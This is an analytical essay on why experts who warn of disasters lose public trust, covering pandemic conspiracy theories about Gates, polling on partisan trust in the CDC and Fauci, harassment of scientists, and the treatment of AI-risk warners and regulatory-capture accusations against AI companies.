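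Part of this result comes from the wording of the questions. To measure conspiracy thinking, Uscinski and colleagues asked whether small groups working in secret control big events such as wars and recessions. Someone who says yes has nearly agreed already that such a group released the virus. The same problem affects a representative German survey, *Conspiracy endorsement and its associations with personality functioning*, which found a correlation of 0.70 between general conspiracy belief and belief in COVID-19 conspiracies. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

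Studies that measure distrust separately find a weaker link. In *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, a study of about 700 people, conspiracy belief correlated at 0.30 with mistrust of what others say and at 0.23 with credulity, a readiness to believe things too easily. Mistrust and credulity can go together, since a person who dismisses everything WHO publishes may still believe a stranger's video.

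### Big causes, intentions and hindsight

One habit of thought that makes plots seem plausible is a preference for big causes of big events. For their 2007 paper *A major event has a major cause*, Leman and Cinnirella gave each of 64 people one of four versions of a story about an attack on an invented president. Participants were more likely to endorse a conspiracy when the president died than when he survived. The experiment was small, with about 16 people for each version. The effect was unrelated to belief in real conspiracy theories, which suggests that sceptics reason this way too.

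In Van Prooijen and Van Dijk's *When consequence size predicts belief in conspiracy theories* (2014), participants read about an African opposition leader who either died in a car crash or survived it. The death led to stronger conspiracy beliefs only among those who took the perspective of the country's citizens. In a pandemic almost everyone is in the citizens' position. A market stall in Wuhan is also a very small cause for millions of deaths. Dore, who helped the psychologist Andy Vonasch with related research, reports two experiments in which people were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about invented major events if the official cause was small.

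Another habit is to assume that people act on purpose. Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, gave students 12 ambiguous sentences, such as "He set the house on fire", and asked what they had imagined and whether it was deliberate. Among the 86 students analysed, those who saw more intention also agreed more with general conspiracy statements, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in their agreement. A second study of 86 students found a similarly weak link (a standardized coefficient of 0.19), and a much stronger one between conspiracy belief and attributing feelings and intentions to animals and objects (0.62).

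These studies cannot show whether seeing intention leads people to believe in conspiracies, because believing in conspiracies might also lead people to see more intention. They also build on experiments by Evelyn Rosset, who argued that people automatically read actions as intentional. One attempt to replicate her results failed. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* adds that not all studies find a link between this bias and conspiracy beliefs.

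In 2018, Pascal Wagner-Egger and colleagues studied teleological thinking, the broader habit of explaining natural things by a purpose, for example that rain falls so that plants can grow. They found a modest link between this habit and conspiracy belief, both among more than 150 Swiss students and among more than 700 people online. This link is also a correlation, but it fits the foreknowledge theory, in which a natural disaster has to serve somebody's purpose.

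Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, may matter more for warners. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published a study in which Israeli students estimated the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A similar error could make Gates's vague warning sound exact in 2020. The evidence that hindsight bias contributes to conspiracy belief is weaker. *Just world beliefs, personal success and beliefs in conspiracy theories* cites the writer Michael Shermer, who lists the bias among four characteristics of conspiracy believers, but this is an argument rather than an experimental result.

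People also look for plots behind events that seem improbable. In five experiments with 2,254 people, participants gave more conspiratorial explanations for an event when it was less probable. PsyPost reported the research, which Marko Kovic of the Zurich Institute of Public Affairs Research co-authored. Someone who does not know how common pandemics are will think Gates's correct warning was more remarkable than it was, and may look for a hidden reason for it.

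Participants in these experiments never judged a person who had predicted a disaster, so the experiments support the explanation only indirectly. Most of the effects are also small. According to *The psychological and political correlates of conspiracy theory beliefs*, cognitive biases appear to predict conspiracy belief less well than personality and political outlook do.

### Findings that did not hold up

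Experiments have mostly failed to support the popular explanation that people turn to conspiracy theories when they feel they have lost control of their lives, as they might in a pandemic. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, ran six online studies in which changing people's sense of control had no effect on their conspiracy beliefs. People who felt less in control did believe more of the theories, so something else may cause both. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* describes another seven experiments without the predicted effect, and a meta-analysis pooling many studies, which found a small effect indistinguishable from zero.

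Research on seeing patterns in random images is also inconsistent. *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise* (Hartmann and Müller, 2023) found that people who reported objects in meaningless images were more likely to believe COVID-19 conspiracy theories. But *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* found no link between conspiracy beliefs and either how well people told real images from noise or how readily they reported seeing something. Believing in conspiracies may also lead people to see more patterns. In an experiment in *Connecting the dots* with about 215 people, those in a pro-conspiracy condition saw more patterns in world events than those in an anti-conspiracy one, though the difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

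The well-known claim that conspiracy believers accept contradictory theories now looks doubtful too. Earlier studies had found that people who believed Princess Diana was murdered were also more likely to believe she faked her death. Van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just dead, not alive* that the many people who reject both stories would produce the same correlation. They tested 28 sets of contradictory theories on 7,641 adults. According to Reason's *This Just In*, people who endorsed one theory were generally less likely to endorse its opposite. People who believe the pandemic was planned may be wrong, but this research gives no reason to think they will accept any theory they hear.

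### The movements that already had the story

Most of the accusation against Gates predates COVID-19. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the Austrian journalist Jane Bürgermeister accused WHO, the United Nations and several political leaders of spreading the virus to reduce the world's population with vaccines. Gates had not yet given his famous warning, so the story did not depend on one.

In a 2010 TED talk on energy and climate, Gates said that good work on vaccines, health care and reproductive health services could lower forecast population growth by perhaps 10 or 15 percent. He meant that parents choose to have fewer children when more of their children survive. Opponents of vaccination presented the remark as a confession that vaccines would kill or sterilize people. When his 2015 warning about pandemics became famous, they already had a motive to attribute to him. In the survey by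 Uscinski and colleagues, belief that the virus was released on purpose correlated at 0.56 with belief that the medical establishment hides the dangers of vaccines.

Believers in a coming world government already suspected a different plot. The John Birch Society, an American anti-communist group founded in 1958, had long warned of a secret effort to put all countries under one authority. When national governments closed businesses in 2020 while WHO gave advice to the whole world, these believers thought it looked like the start of that effort. In June 2020 the World Economic Forum, one of the hosts of Event 201, launched an economic recovery plan called the "Great Reset", and many believers took the name as an admission of the plot.

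The microchip was also an old idea. The Book of Revelation describes a mark on the hand or forehead without which nobody can buy or sell. Since at least the 1980s, some American preachers had linked this mark to barcodes and later to implants. They and their audiences could easily fit a digital vaccination certificate into the same prophecy.

These movements help explain why the accusers chose Gates rather than Osterholm. Gates was rich, paid for vaccines on several continents and worked with WHO, so he fit both the vaccine story and the world-government story. Whitney Phillips, who studied online media at Syracuse University, said his fame let him serve as "kind of an abstract boogeyman". Osterholm had no comparable role for activists to write about. The 2015 video gave them a short clip that seemed to prove what they had been saying for years.

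### When suspicion is reasonable

One can object that this line of research treats suspicion as a defect and so avoids the questions suspicious people ask. Powerful people do conspire. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, cite American activists who suspected in the 1960s that the government was infiltrating and undermining their movements. Burglars later broke into an FBI office and found documents that proved the activists right.

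Some real conspiracies have involved public health. The US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis from 1932 to 1972 to study the disease. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden's family. After cases like these, doubting a health official's word is not irrational.

Imhoff and Bertlich also report evidence that researchers have exaggerated how badly believers think. In one study, participants who did worse on a test of analytic thinking were more likely to believe invented conspiracy theories that were implausible, but the test did not predict belief in plausible ones. A follow-up experiment that supplied evidence for or against the same kind of explanation had similar results. Much of the earlier research had asked only about implausible theories, so it may have measured a willingness to believe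 unsupported claims in general. *Is it pathological to believe conspiracy theories?* adds that the biases involved can be observed in everyone. That includes the scientists who dismissed a laboratory accident too soon in the *Lancet* letter.

The objection is right that biased people can hold true beliefs, so the case against the foreknowledge theory has to rest on the evidence about the warners. That evidence supports the complaints about concealment by Morens and Daszak, Gates's unaccountable influence, and his incomplete account of his meetings with Epstein. A laboratory accident in Wuhan also remains possible. But there is no good evidence that any of the warners planned the pandemic or knew of it in advance.

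It is not absurd to suspect a specialist of causing the danger he works on. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters partly out of fear for the future of his vaccine programme. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. But investigators knew that Ivins controlled a flask of closely related spores, and they had records of unexplained late nights in his laboratory. Gates's accusers have never produced comparable evidence.

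## How party loyalty, policy power and real mistakes affected trust

In March 2020, Americans' party affiliation was only weakly related to whether they thought someone had released the virus on purpose. By September, it predicted well whether they trusted Fauci. Many people who never believed in a plot also turned against him, so the appeal of conspiracy theories cannot explain most of the partisan split in trust.

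Other explanations may account for the distrust better. People may have followed partisan cues, resented experts with power over restrictions, or noticed that experts made mistakes and overstated what they knew.

If people took cues from party leaders, an expert should have lost trust mainly among supporters of the party whose leaders attacked him, and trust in an agency should shift when the other party takes control of it. If people resented officials' power over policy, the officials behind closures and mandates should have lost the most trust and regained some of it once the rules ended. If mistakes were the cause, trust should have fallen among supporters of both parties after each mistake became known, and fallen most for the experts who made the most mistakes.

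### Trust in the CDC under three administrations

Control of the CDC passed from Trump to Biden in January 2021 and back to Trump in January 2025. These transfers provide a rough natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes one condition while much else stays the same.

KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025) reports that overall trust in the CDC fell from 85% at the start of the pandemic to 57% in July 2025. Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose trust dropped from 90% in March 2020 to 40% in September 2023, then partly recovered after Trump won the 2024 election and made Kennedy health secretary. Democrats' trust held up through Biden's presidency and then fell. By January 2026, when KFF (2026) interviewed 1,426 adults, the parties were only 12 points apart. The table also includes April 2025 figures from CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting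 vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls* and the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*.

| KFF poll | President | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Trump | 90% | about 85% | 85% |
| September 2023 | Biden | 40% | 88% | – |
| April 2025 | Trump | 51% | 70% | – |
| January 2026 | Trump | 43% | 55% | 47% |

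Hamel and Kearney (2026) note in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* that KFF changed its wording, asking about information on the coronavirus in 2020 and about vaccines in later polls.

The reversal in 2025 supports the idea that people follow partisan cues. In January 2025, 85% of Democrats still trusted the CDC to make the right health recommendations (KFF, 2025). That question differed from the one that produced the later figure of 70%, but the result suggests that most of the Democrats' fall came within three months of Trump's return. Resentment of restrictions cannot explain the fall, because Kennedy's CDC was not closing schools or requiring vaccination.

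Party loyalty explains the earlier declines in Republican trust less well. Republican trust in the CDC fell by 30 points between March and September 2020, while Trump was president and his appointee ran the agency, so Republicans were clearly not just trusting whatever their own side controlled. They could still have been following Trump, who complained in July 2020 that the CDC's guidelines for reopening schools were too tough and expensive.

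Republican trust also never returned to close to 90%. Partisan cues could explain this too, since Kennedy had called the CDC "a cesspool of corruption" before he took charge of it and later told Congress that it was in trouble. Republicans were hearing that they should trust Kennedy rather than the agency, and in January 2025, 81% of them trusted his health recommendations while 39% trusted the CDC's. But lasting anger about the pandemic, or a judgement that the CDC had handled it badly, would have produced the same result. The drop from 51% to 43% may mean little, because the margin of error for each party is about six points.

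A more serious flaw in the natural experiment is that the agency's conduct changed along with its leadership. Kennedy dismissed the vaccine advisory committee in June 2025, and the administration fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, that August after less than a month in the job. In January 2026 the CDC announced changes that, together with others made since October, cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Among adults who had heard at least something about the new schedule, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said more. A Democrat who stopped trusting the CDC after these events may have been judging its decisions rather than following party leaders.

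The timing of the fall in Democrats' trust does not show what caused it. In KFF's polls, their trust fell 33 points between September 2023 and January 2026, and 18 of those points were lost by mid-April 2025, before any of these events. But the health department had begun dismissing thousands of staff on 1 April, and another series of polls found that Democrats still trusted the CDC two months into Trump's second term.

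That series comes from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026), which PBS covered in June 2026. In March 2025, 92% of Democrats trusted the CDC's recommendations, but a year later 34% did. Trust fell from 77% to 47% among independents and rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%. Overall trust dropped from 77% to 50%, after staying between 74% and 78% since 2022. If Democrats had reacted only to the change of president, their trust should already have fallen by March 2025.

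A 58-point fall in one year is probably an overestimate, however. In *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that the order of the questions made partisan answers more likely. The pollsters asked about the CDC straight after two questions that mentioned the periods before and during the Trump administration. KFF's online dashboard (KFF, 2026), updated in July, shows that half of adults trust the CDC, with similar shares in each party.

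Jamieson's own centre, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found a smaller change. In August 2025 it reported that 64% of adults were confident in the CDC's public health information, down from 72% a year earlier. About nine in ten Democrats had been confident in the main federal health agencies before Trump's return, and about two-thirds still were. Republican confidence in the CDC rose by only a quarter as much as Democratic confidence fell. Independents' confidence had barely changed, so they may have turned against the agency later, or the Harvard question may have exaggerated their fall as well.

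The new distrust was fairly selective. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 79% trusted professional groups such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 78% trusted university scientists. In a March 2026 Axios/Ipsos survey, reported in CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, 35% had more confidence in the academy's guidelines than in the CDC's, and 8% had more in the CDC's. But in the Harvard poll, trust also fell by 14 points for state health departments and 12 points for local ones, although neither had fired CDC staff or changed the national vaccine schedule.

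### What experiments show about taking sides

In polls, it is hard to separate the effect on trust of what an institution did from the effect of what party leaders said about it. Experimenters can vary one while holding the other constant.

Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read a summary of an editorial in which the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Biden for president, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

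Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.39 to 1.35. Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for an article from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, though much less, and it changed hardly anyone's view of the candidates.

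Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that the first group learned something new about the journal and revised their opinion of it. That is not unreasonable, because a reader who learns that a journal has endorsed a candidate has some reason to wonder whether its other judgements lean the same way.

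Zhang measured these effects once, minutes after people read the message, so nobody knows how long they last. *Nature* chose to endorse Biden, whereas Fauci endorsed nobody in 2020 and looked like an opponent of Trump mostly because Trump attacked him. Fauci's position was closer to *Nature*'s after January 2021, when he worked for Biden. Scientists who argue for a policy seem to risk much less credibility than those who endorse a candidate. Zhang cites a 2017 experiment in which Kotcher and colleagues found that climate scientists lost little or no credibility when they argued for a policy.

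*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested Fauci's influence directly in a larger set of ten experiments, with 85,191 people in all. In October 2020, the researchers asked almost 15,000 Americans how likely they would be to take a free COVID-19 vaccine, and varied who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement made Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing, and cut average willingness by about 9 points. Fauci's endorsement raised it by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

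This is surprising, because only 48% of Republicans had told KFF a month earlier that they trusted Fauci. Some who told pollsters they distrusted him apparently still cared what he thought of a vaccine. People may say they distrust him partly to show support for their own side, but that can't be the only reason, since the Trump supporters in Zhang's study changed what they asked to read as well as what they said.

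Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the test in spring 2021 with 7,249 unvaccinated people. Fauci's endorsement no longer made people more willing to get vaccinated, and Biden's endorsement reduced willingness by almost 10 points. But the most willing people had already been vaccinated by then, so the two tests covered different kinds of people, and comparing them does not measure how far Fauci's influence had declined.

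The effect of political criticism also seems to depend on who makes it. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust in COVID-19 science more than criticism from Republicans did. People probably expected Republicans to criticize the scientists and took more notice when the scientists' usual allies did. If so, the Democrats who criticized Daszak at his 2024 hearing may have damaged trust in him more than years of Republican attacks.

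### Power over other people's lives

In early May 2020, John Evans and Eszter Hargittai surveyed 1,593 Americans for *Who Doesn't Trust Fauci?* (2020). They asked separately whether scientists understood the virus and whether scientists shared the respondent's values. Republicans and independents were less trusting than Democrats on both questions. African Americans were also less trusting on both. Working-class men and people outside cities tended to accept that scientists understood the virus but doubted that scientists shared their values.

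That pattern fits resentment of power better than disbelief in science. People can accept every fact about a virus and still object when someone with a secure salary recommends closing their workplaces. But few people objected to experts' influence at that stage. According to Scientific American's *Why Would Anyone Distrust Anthony Fauci?*, which describes the same survey, 65% wanted pandemic scientists to have a great deal of influence over decisions and another 25% wanted a fair amount. The article suggests that Fauci reminded people of the difference in values whenever he said "should", and that he would keep more trust by describing the situation and leaving the instructions to politicians. This advice is plausible, but it comes from a survey, and nobody tested it on Fauci.

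Evans and Hargittai also found little direct effect of Trump's criticism of scientists. This is only weak evidence against an effect of partisan cues, because they finished their survey before Trump's open quarrel with Fauci over schools and before most of the fall in Republicans' trust.

Germany's main parties agreed on the restrictions, so party conflict cannot easily explain German views on scientists' role in politics. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that the share of Germans who thought political decisions should be based on science rose from 56% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020. The share who thought scientists should not get involved in politics also rose. The 2019 questions were about climate change, so the change of subject may account for part of the difference. Still, many Germans apparently wanted politicians to listen to scientists without scientists taking on a political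 role themselves.

Most people in most countries still trusted scientists after most governments had spent months limiting daily life, and wanted them to take a larger part in policymaking (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*). The researchers surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 (*Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*). They surveyed each country only once, so trust could have been higher before the pandemic.

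Baxter-King and colleagues tested mandates too. They asked 10,298 unvaccinated Americans to imagine going to a restaurant, concert or sports game, or taking a trip, and told some of them they would need proof of vaccination. In most scenarios, the requirement made people slightly more willing to get vaccinated, and it did not consistently widen the gap between the parties. This is evidence against the idea that mandates provoke immediate defiance. It is weaker evidence about trust, because people can obey a rule and still resent whoever made it.

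Some distrust also spread to people's own doctors, who had no power over restrictions. KFF found that the share of Republicans who trusted their own doctor's recommendations fell from 94% to 84% between June 2023 and January 2025, after the restrictions had ended. Independents' trust fell by almost as much. KFF suggests that people may have been losing trust in professions generally.

### Mistakes and changes of advice

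Mistakes alone cannot explain the partisan split in trust in the CDC. Republicans and Democrats heard about the same mistakes, but until 2025 only Republicans lost much trust in the agency.

Real mistakes may still have been necessary for the loss of trust, because the attacks might have persuaded fewer people without them. When Trump's aides gave reporters a list of statements they said Fauci had got wrong, they gave a partisan cue, but some of the errors on the list were real. A Republican who heard every week about the change of advice on masks had more reason to remember it than a Democrat whose leaders excused it. Polls can't show how much of the loss of trust came from a mistake and how much came from the politicians who publicized it.

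Experts can also lose trust by admitting doubt, which is one reason officials are tempted to sound certain. Kreps and Kriner found that stressing the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections reduced trust in some situations. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support at first, but later reversals weakened that gain or even reduced trust in science. Fauci faced this choice over masks and herd immunity, and he often gave the confident answer.

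Admitting doubt seems to damage trust more with some audiences than with others. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected the damage to be greatest among people who already believed what the evidence showed. If so, an official who admitted in 2020 that the evidence for masks was limited would have disappointed people who favoured masks and perhaps reassured people who did not. Admitting doubt might then narrow a partisan gap in trust without raising trust overall.

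There is some evidence that people forgive a change of advice if the new advice is clear. In June 2021 the CDC said that only unvaccinated people needed masks in indoor public places. Baxter-King and colleagues found that mentioning the CDC's recommendation raised support for this policy from 24% to 30%. By September the Delta variant had spread and the CDC wanted everyone to wear masks indoors again. Mentioning the CDC raised support for that policy too, but only by 1.5 points, from 68%. Republicans and Democrats moved by similar amounts both times. Even after the reversal, mentioning the CDC did not lower Republicans' support, although their stated trust in it was already far below its 2020 level.

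Many Democrats and Republicans now doubt the agencies' motives. In January 2026, only 44% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans told KFF they had at least some confidence that federal health agencies based decisions on science rather than officials' personal views. The two groups may have different officials in mind, with Republicans thinking of Fauci and Democrats of Kennedy. To regain the trust of both, an agency would have to show that its advice does not depend on who runs it, which is difficult when party control changes every few years.

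### Whether visibility was enough

Many scientists with no official power and no quarrel with a party leader also met hostility, as would be expected if fame alone attracted it. *Nature*'s 2021 survey, the source of the 15% figure for death threats, covered 321 scientists in 20 countries who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. More than one in five had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and six had been physically attacked, according to The Medical Republic's *Scientists endure a pandemic of abuse*. HR Career's *Scientists report COVID backlash* reports that 81% had experienced at least occasional personal attacks after speaking to the media. More than a quarter usually or always faced trolling or personal attacks afterward, according to Asia Research News.

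These figures probably overstate how common abuse was. The scientists chose whether to answer an emailed invitation, as *Nature*'s features editor acknowledged in *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic*, and those with a bad experience had more reason to reply. *Nature* also had no comparison group of scientists who had stayed out of the media.

Even so, about a fifth of the respondents reported no personal attacks, so visibility made abuse likely but not certain. Scientists who had been prominent before 2020 told *Nature* that the abuse was new to them, according to an extract from the Genetic Literacy Project. This suggests that their subject mattered as well as their visibility. Researchers on climate change, vaccination and gun violence had faced similar campaigns earlier.

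Even scientists with little power were targeted. Danielle Anderson, an Australian virologist who had worked at the Wuhan institute, criticized the laboratory-leak theory and received an email telling her to "eat a bat and die", according to the BBC's *Covid*. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool had published a favourable review of ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. He withdrew and revised it after doubts arose about the data in one of the main studies, and people who believed in the drug sent him pictures of coffins. Hill was abused for correcting himself, which critics of Fauci say experts should do.

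Abuse of this kind is different from a collapse in public trust. A few hundred angry people can make a scientist's life miserable even if most of the country has never heard of him. Turning half the voters against someone takes a much larger audience, and usually a party or a television network.

### The explanations applied to the warners

The comparison with Birx suggests that partisan cues best explain why trust in Fauci first fell. His power and mistakes probably mattered more from 2021, although working for Biden also made him a more obvious partisan target.

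Partisan cues explain only part of the hostility toward Gates. He had no power to close schools, and he had made no mistake as serious as Fauci's over the herd immunity figures. Partisan media carried the accusations to a larger audience, but the older stories about vaccines and world government probably mattered more.

Of the three explanations, real mistakes best fit Daszak's case, if concealment counts as a mistake. Democrats criticized Daszak even though they had a partisan reason to defend him, since Trump had cancelled his grant.

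Osterholm kept his post and audience after his failed forecast of 2021, which suggests that mistakes alone were not enough to turn the public against someone. But he had no power over restrictions, and no party leader mounted a campaign against him. Hatchett had helped design the early school closure policy, yet few of the people who hated it knew his name. People seem to have blamed the officials they saw announcing or defending restrictions, regardless of who had first thought of them.

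Drosten's career survived, but he received death threats even though no major party opposed him. This suggests that fame and a role advising the government can be enough to attract such threats.

None of these studies isolates the effect of an earlier warning. Zhang varied a political endorsement, Baxter-King and colleagues varied the endorser of a vaccine, and *Nature* did not compare scientists who had predicted a pandemic with those who had not. A researcher could test the effect by describing the same expert to two groups, telling only one that he had warned of a pandemic in 2015, and showing half of each group an attack on him by a party leader. Until then, the view that warning by itself does an expert little harm is an inference from a few cases, such as Osterholm and Borio, who warned clearly and kept their standing.

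A warning could also harm the expert who made it indirectly, by making him more exposed to attack. Journalists look for people who were right, so an expert with a famous forecast gets more interviews and becomes better known, and governments may ask him for advice. Most people who watched Gates's talk did so only after the pandemic had begun, when his accusers were already sharing it.

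## What has happened to AI warners so far

AI warners include professors, activists, executives and former employees, who say similar things but have very different amounts to gain. Differences in how they are treated therefore give some further evidence of how much hostility a warning attracts by itself. The comparison with pandemic warners is limited because no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can accuse AI warners of having planned one. Their critics mostly say they invented the danger or exaggerated it for profit.

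### The warners and their stakes

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two of the most prominent signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had shared computing's highest award for the research behind today's AI. Hinton had left Google that month so he could speak freely, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. Bengio set up a non-profit in 2025 to develop safer AI, and in October 2026 he urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies building the most advanced models. Both men have reputations to protect, and Bengio needs donors, but neither runs a company that would gain from rules on its rivals.

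Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are independent advocates at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky founded 25 years ago. They published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and want governments to stop superhuman AI from being developed. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they treated persuading the public as a distraction for decades before they tried it. Their institute depends on donations, and they have spent their careers on this one danger, so they would lose a great deal if they decided they were wrong.

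Company leaders have by far the largest stakes. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

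Amodei defends building something he considers dangerous by arguing that the size of the risk depends on who builds it and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by making rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, expressed a related worry in a survey that Transformer quotes. He said that if people deeply concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

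Staff who resign usually have less to gain. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. But people who leave may become well known, and some, including Kokotajlo, go on to run organisations that study the danger.

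Like the pandemic warners, these people agree more about the hazard than the response. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither possible nor desirable. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making the risk very small would take many years.

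### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, has been the most persistent critic of the company leaders. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge when Amodei published his plan for legislation on 30 November 2026. Amodei wanted compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Under his plan, the government could also block training or releases.

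*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's reply that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right about fixed costs, since an audit that costs the same for everyone is a small expense for Anthropic and could be a serious one for a start-up. But Amodei was outlining rules for frontier models, so the burden on small companies would depend on which models Congress chose to cover. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

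A shared delay could also protect whichever company was ahead when it began. Amodei wrote in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a suspicious reader could take it as a motive. Anthropic has on its own delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, a much shorter wait than Amodei wants the law to impose. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. One morning's share price proves little, but it gives no sign that investors expected the plan to hurt the company.

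Suspicion of the companies extends beyond Trump's allies. The conservative columnist Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needed the industry to keep its "effective oligopoly". On the left, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

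In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He said they should be disciplined by product liability, under which people can sue over harm from a product, rather than by a system of government approval. Liability avoids the problem of companies writing their own rules. It works less well for a disaster too large for any company to pay for, and it does not help a company that wants to slow down but fears its competitors will not.

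The charge of capture is a good reason to read the companies' bills closely, but it can't show that the danger isn't real. A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. In the 1980s, DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support phasing them out. It stood to gain from selling substitutes, but the damage was real. Capture also doesn't explain the warnings of Hinton, Coxon or Yudkowsky. There is also some evidence that commercial pressure discourages warnings. A former OpenAI researcher says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that staff at OpenAI faced "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides.

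### Claims of a hoax and who pays for the warnings

President Trump made the claims closest to the pandemic conspiracy theories. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with the Russia investigation and climate change (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and competition from freely downloadable models. Sacks also spoke of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

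These accounts do not fit together well. Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, while Sacks says they want the rules because their companies would benefit. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Amodei's essay did closely follow the resignation. But Coxon had accused Anthropic itself of acting irresponsibly, and it would be strange for the company to arrange that accusation shortly before selling shares to the public.

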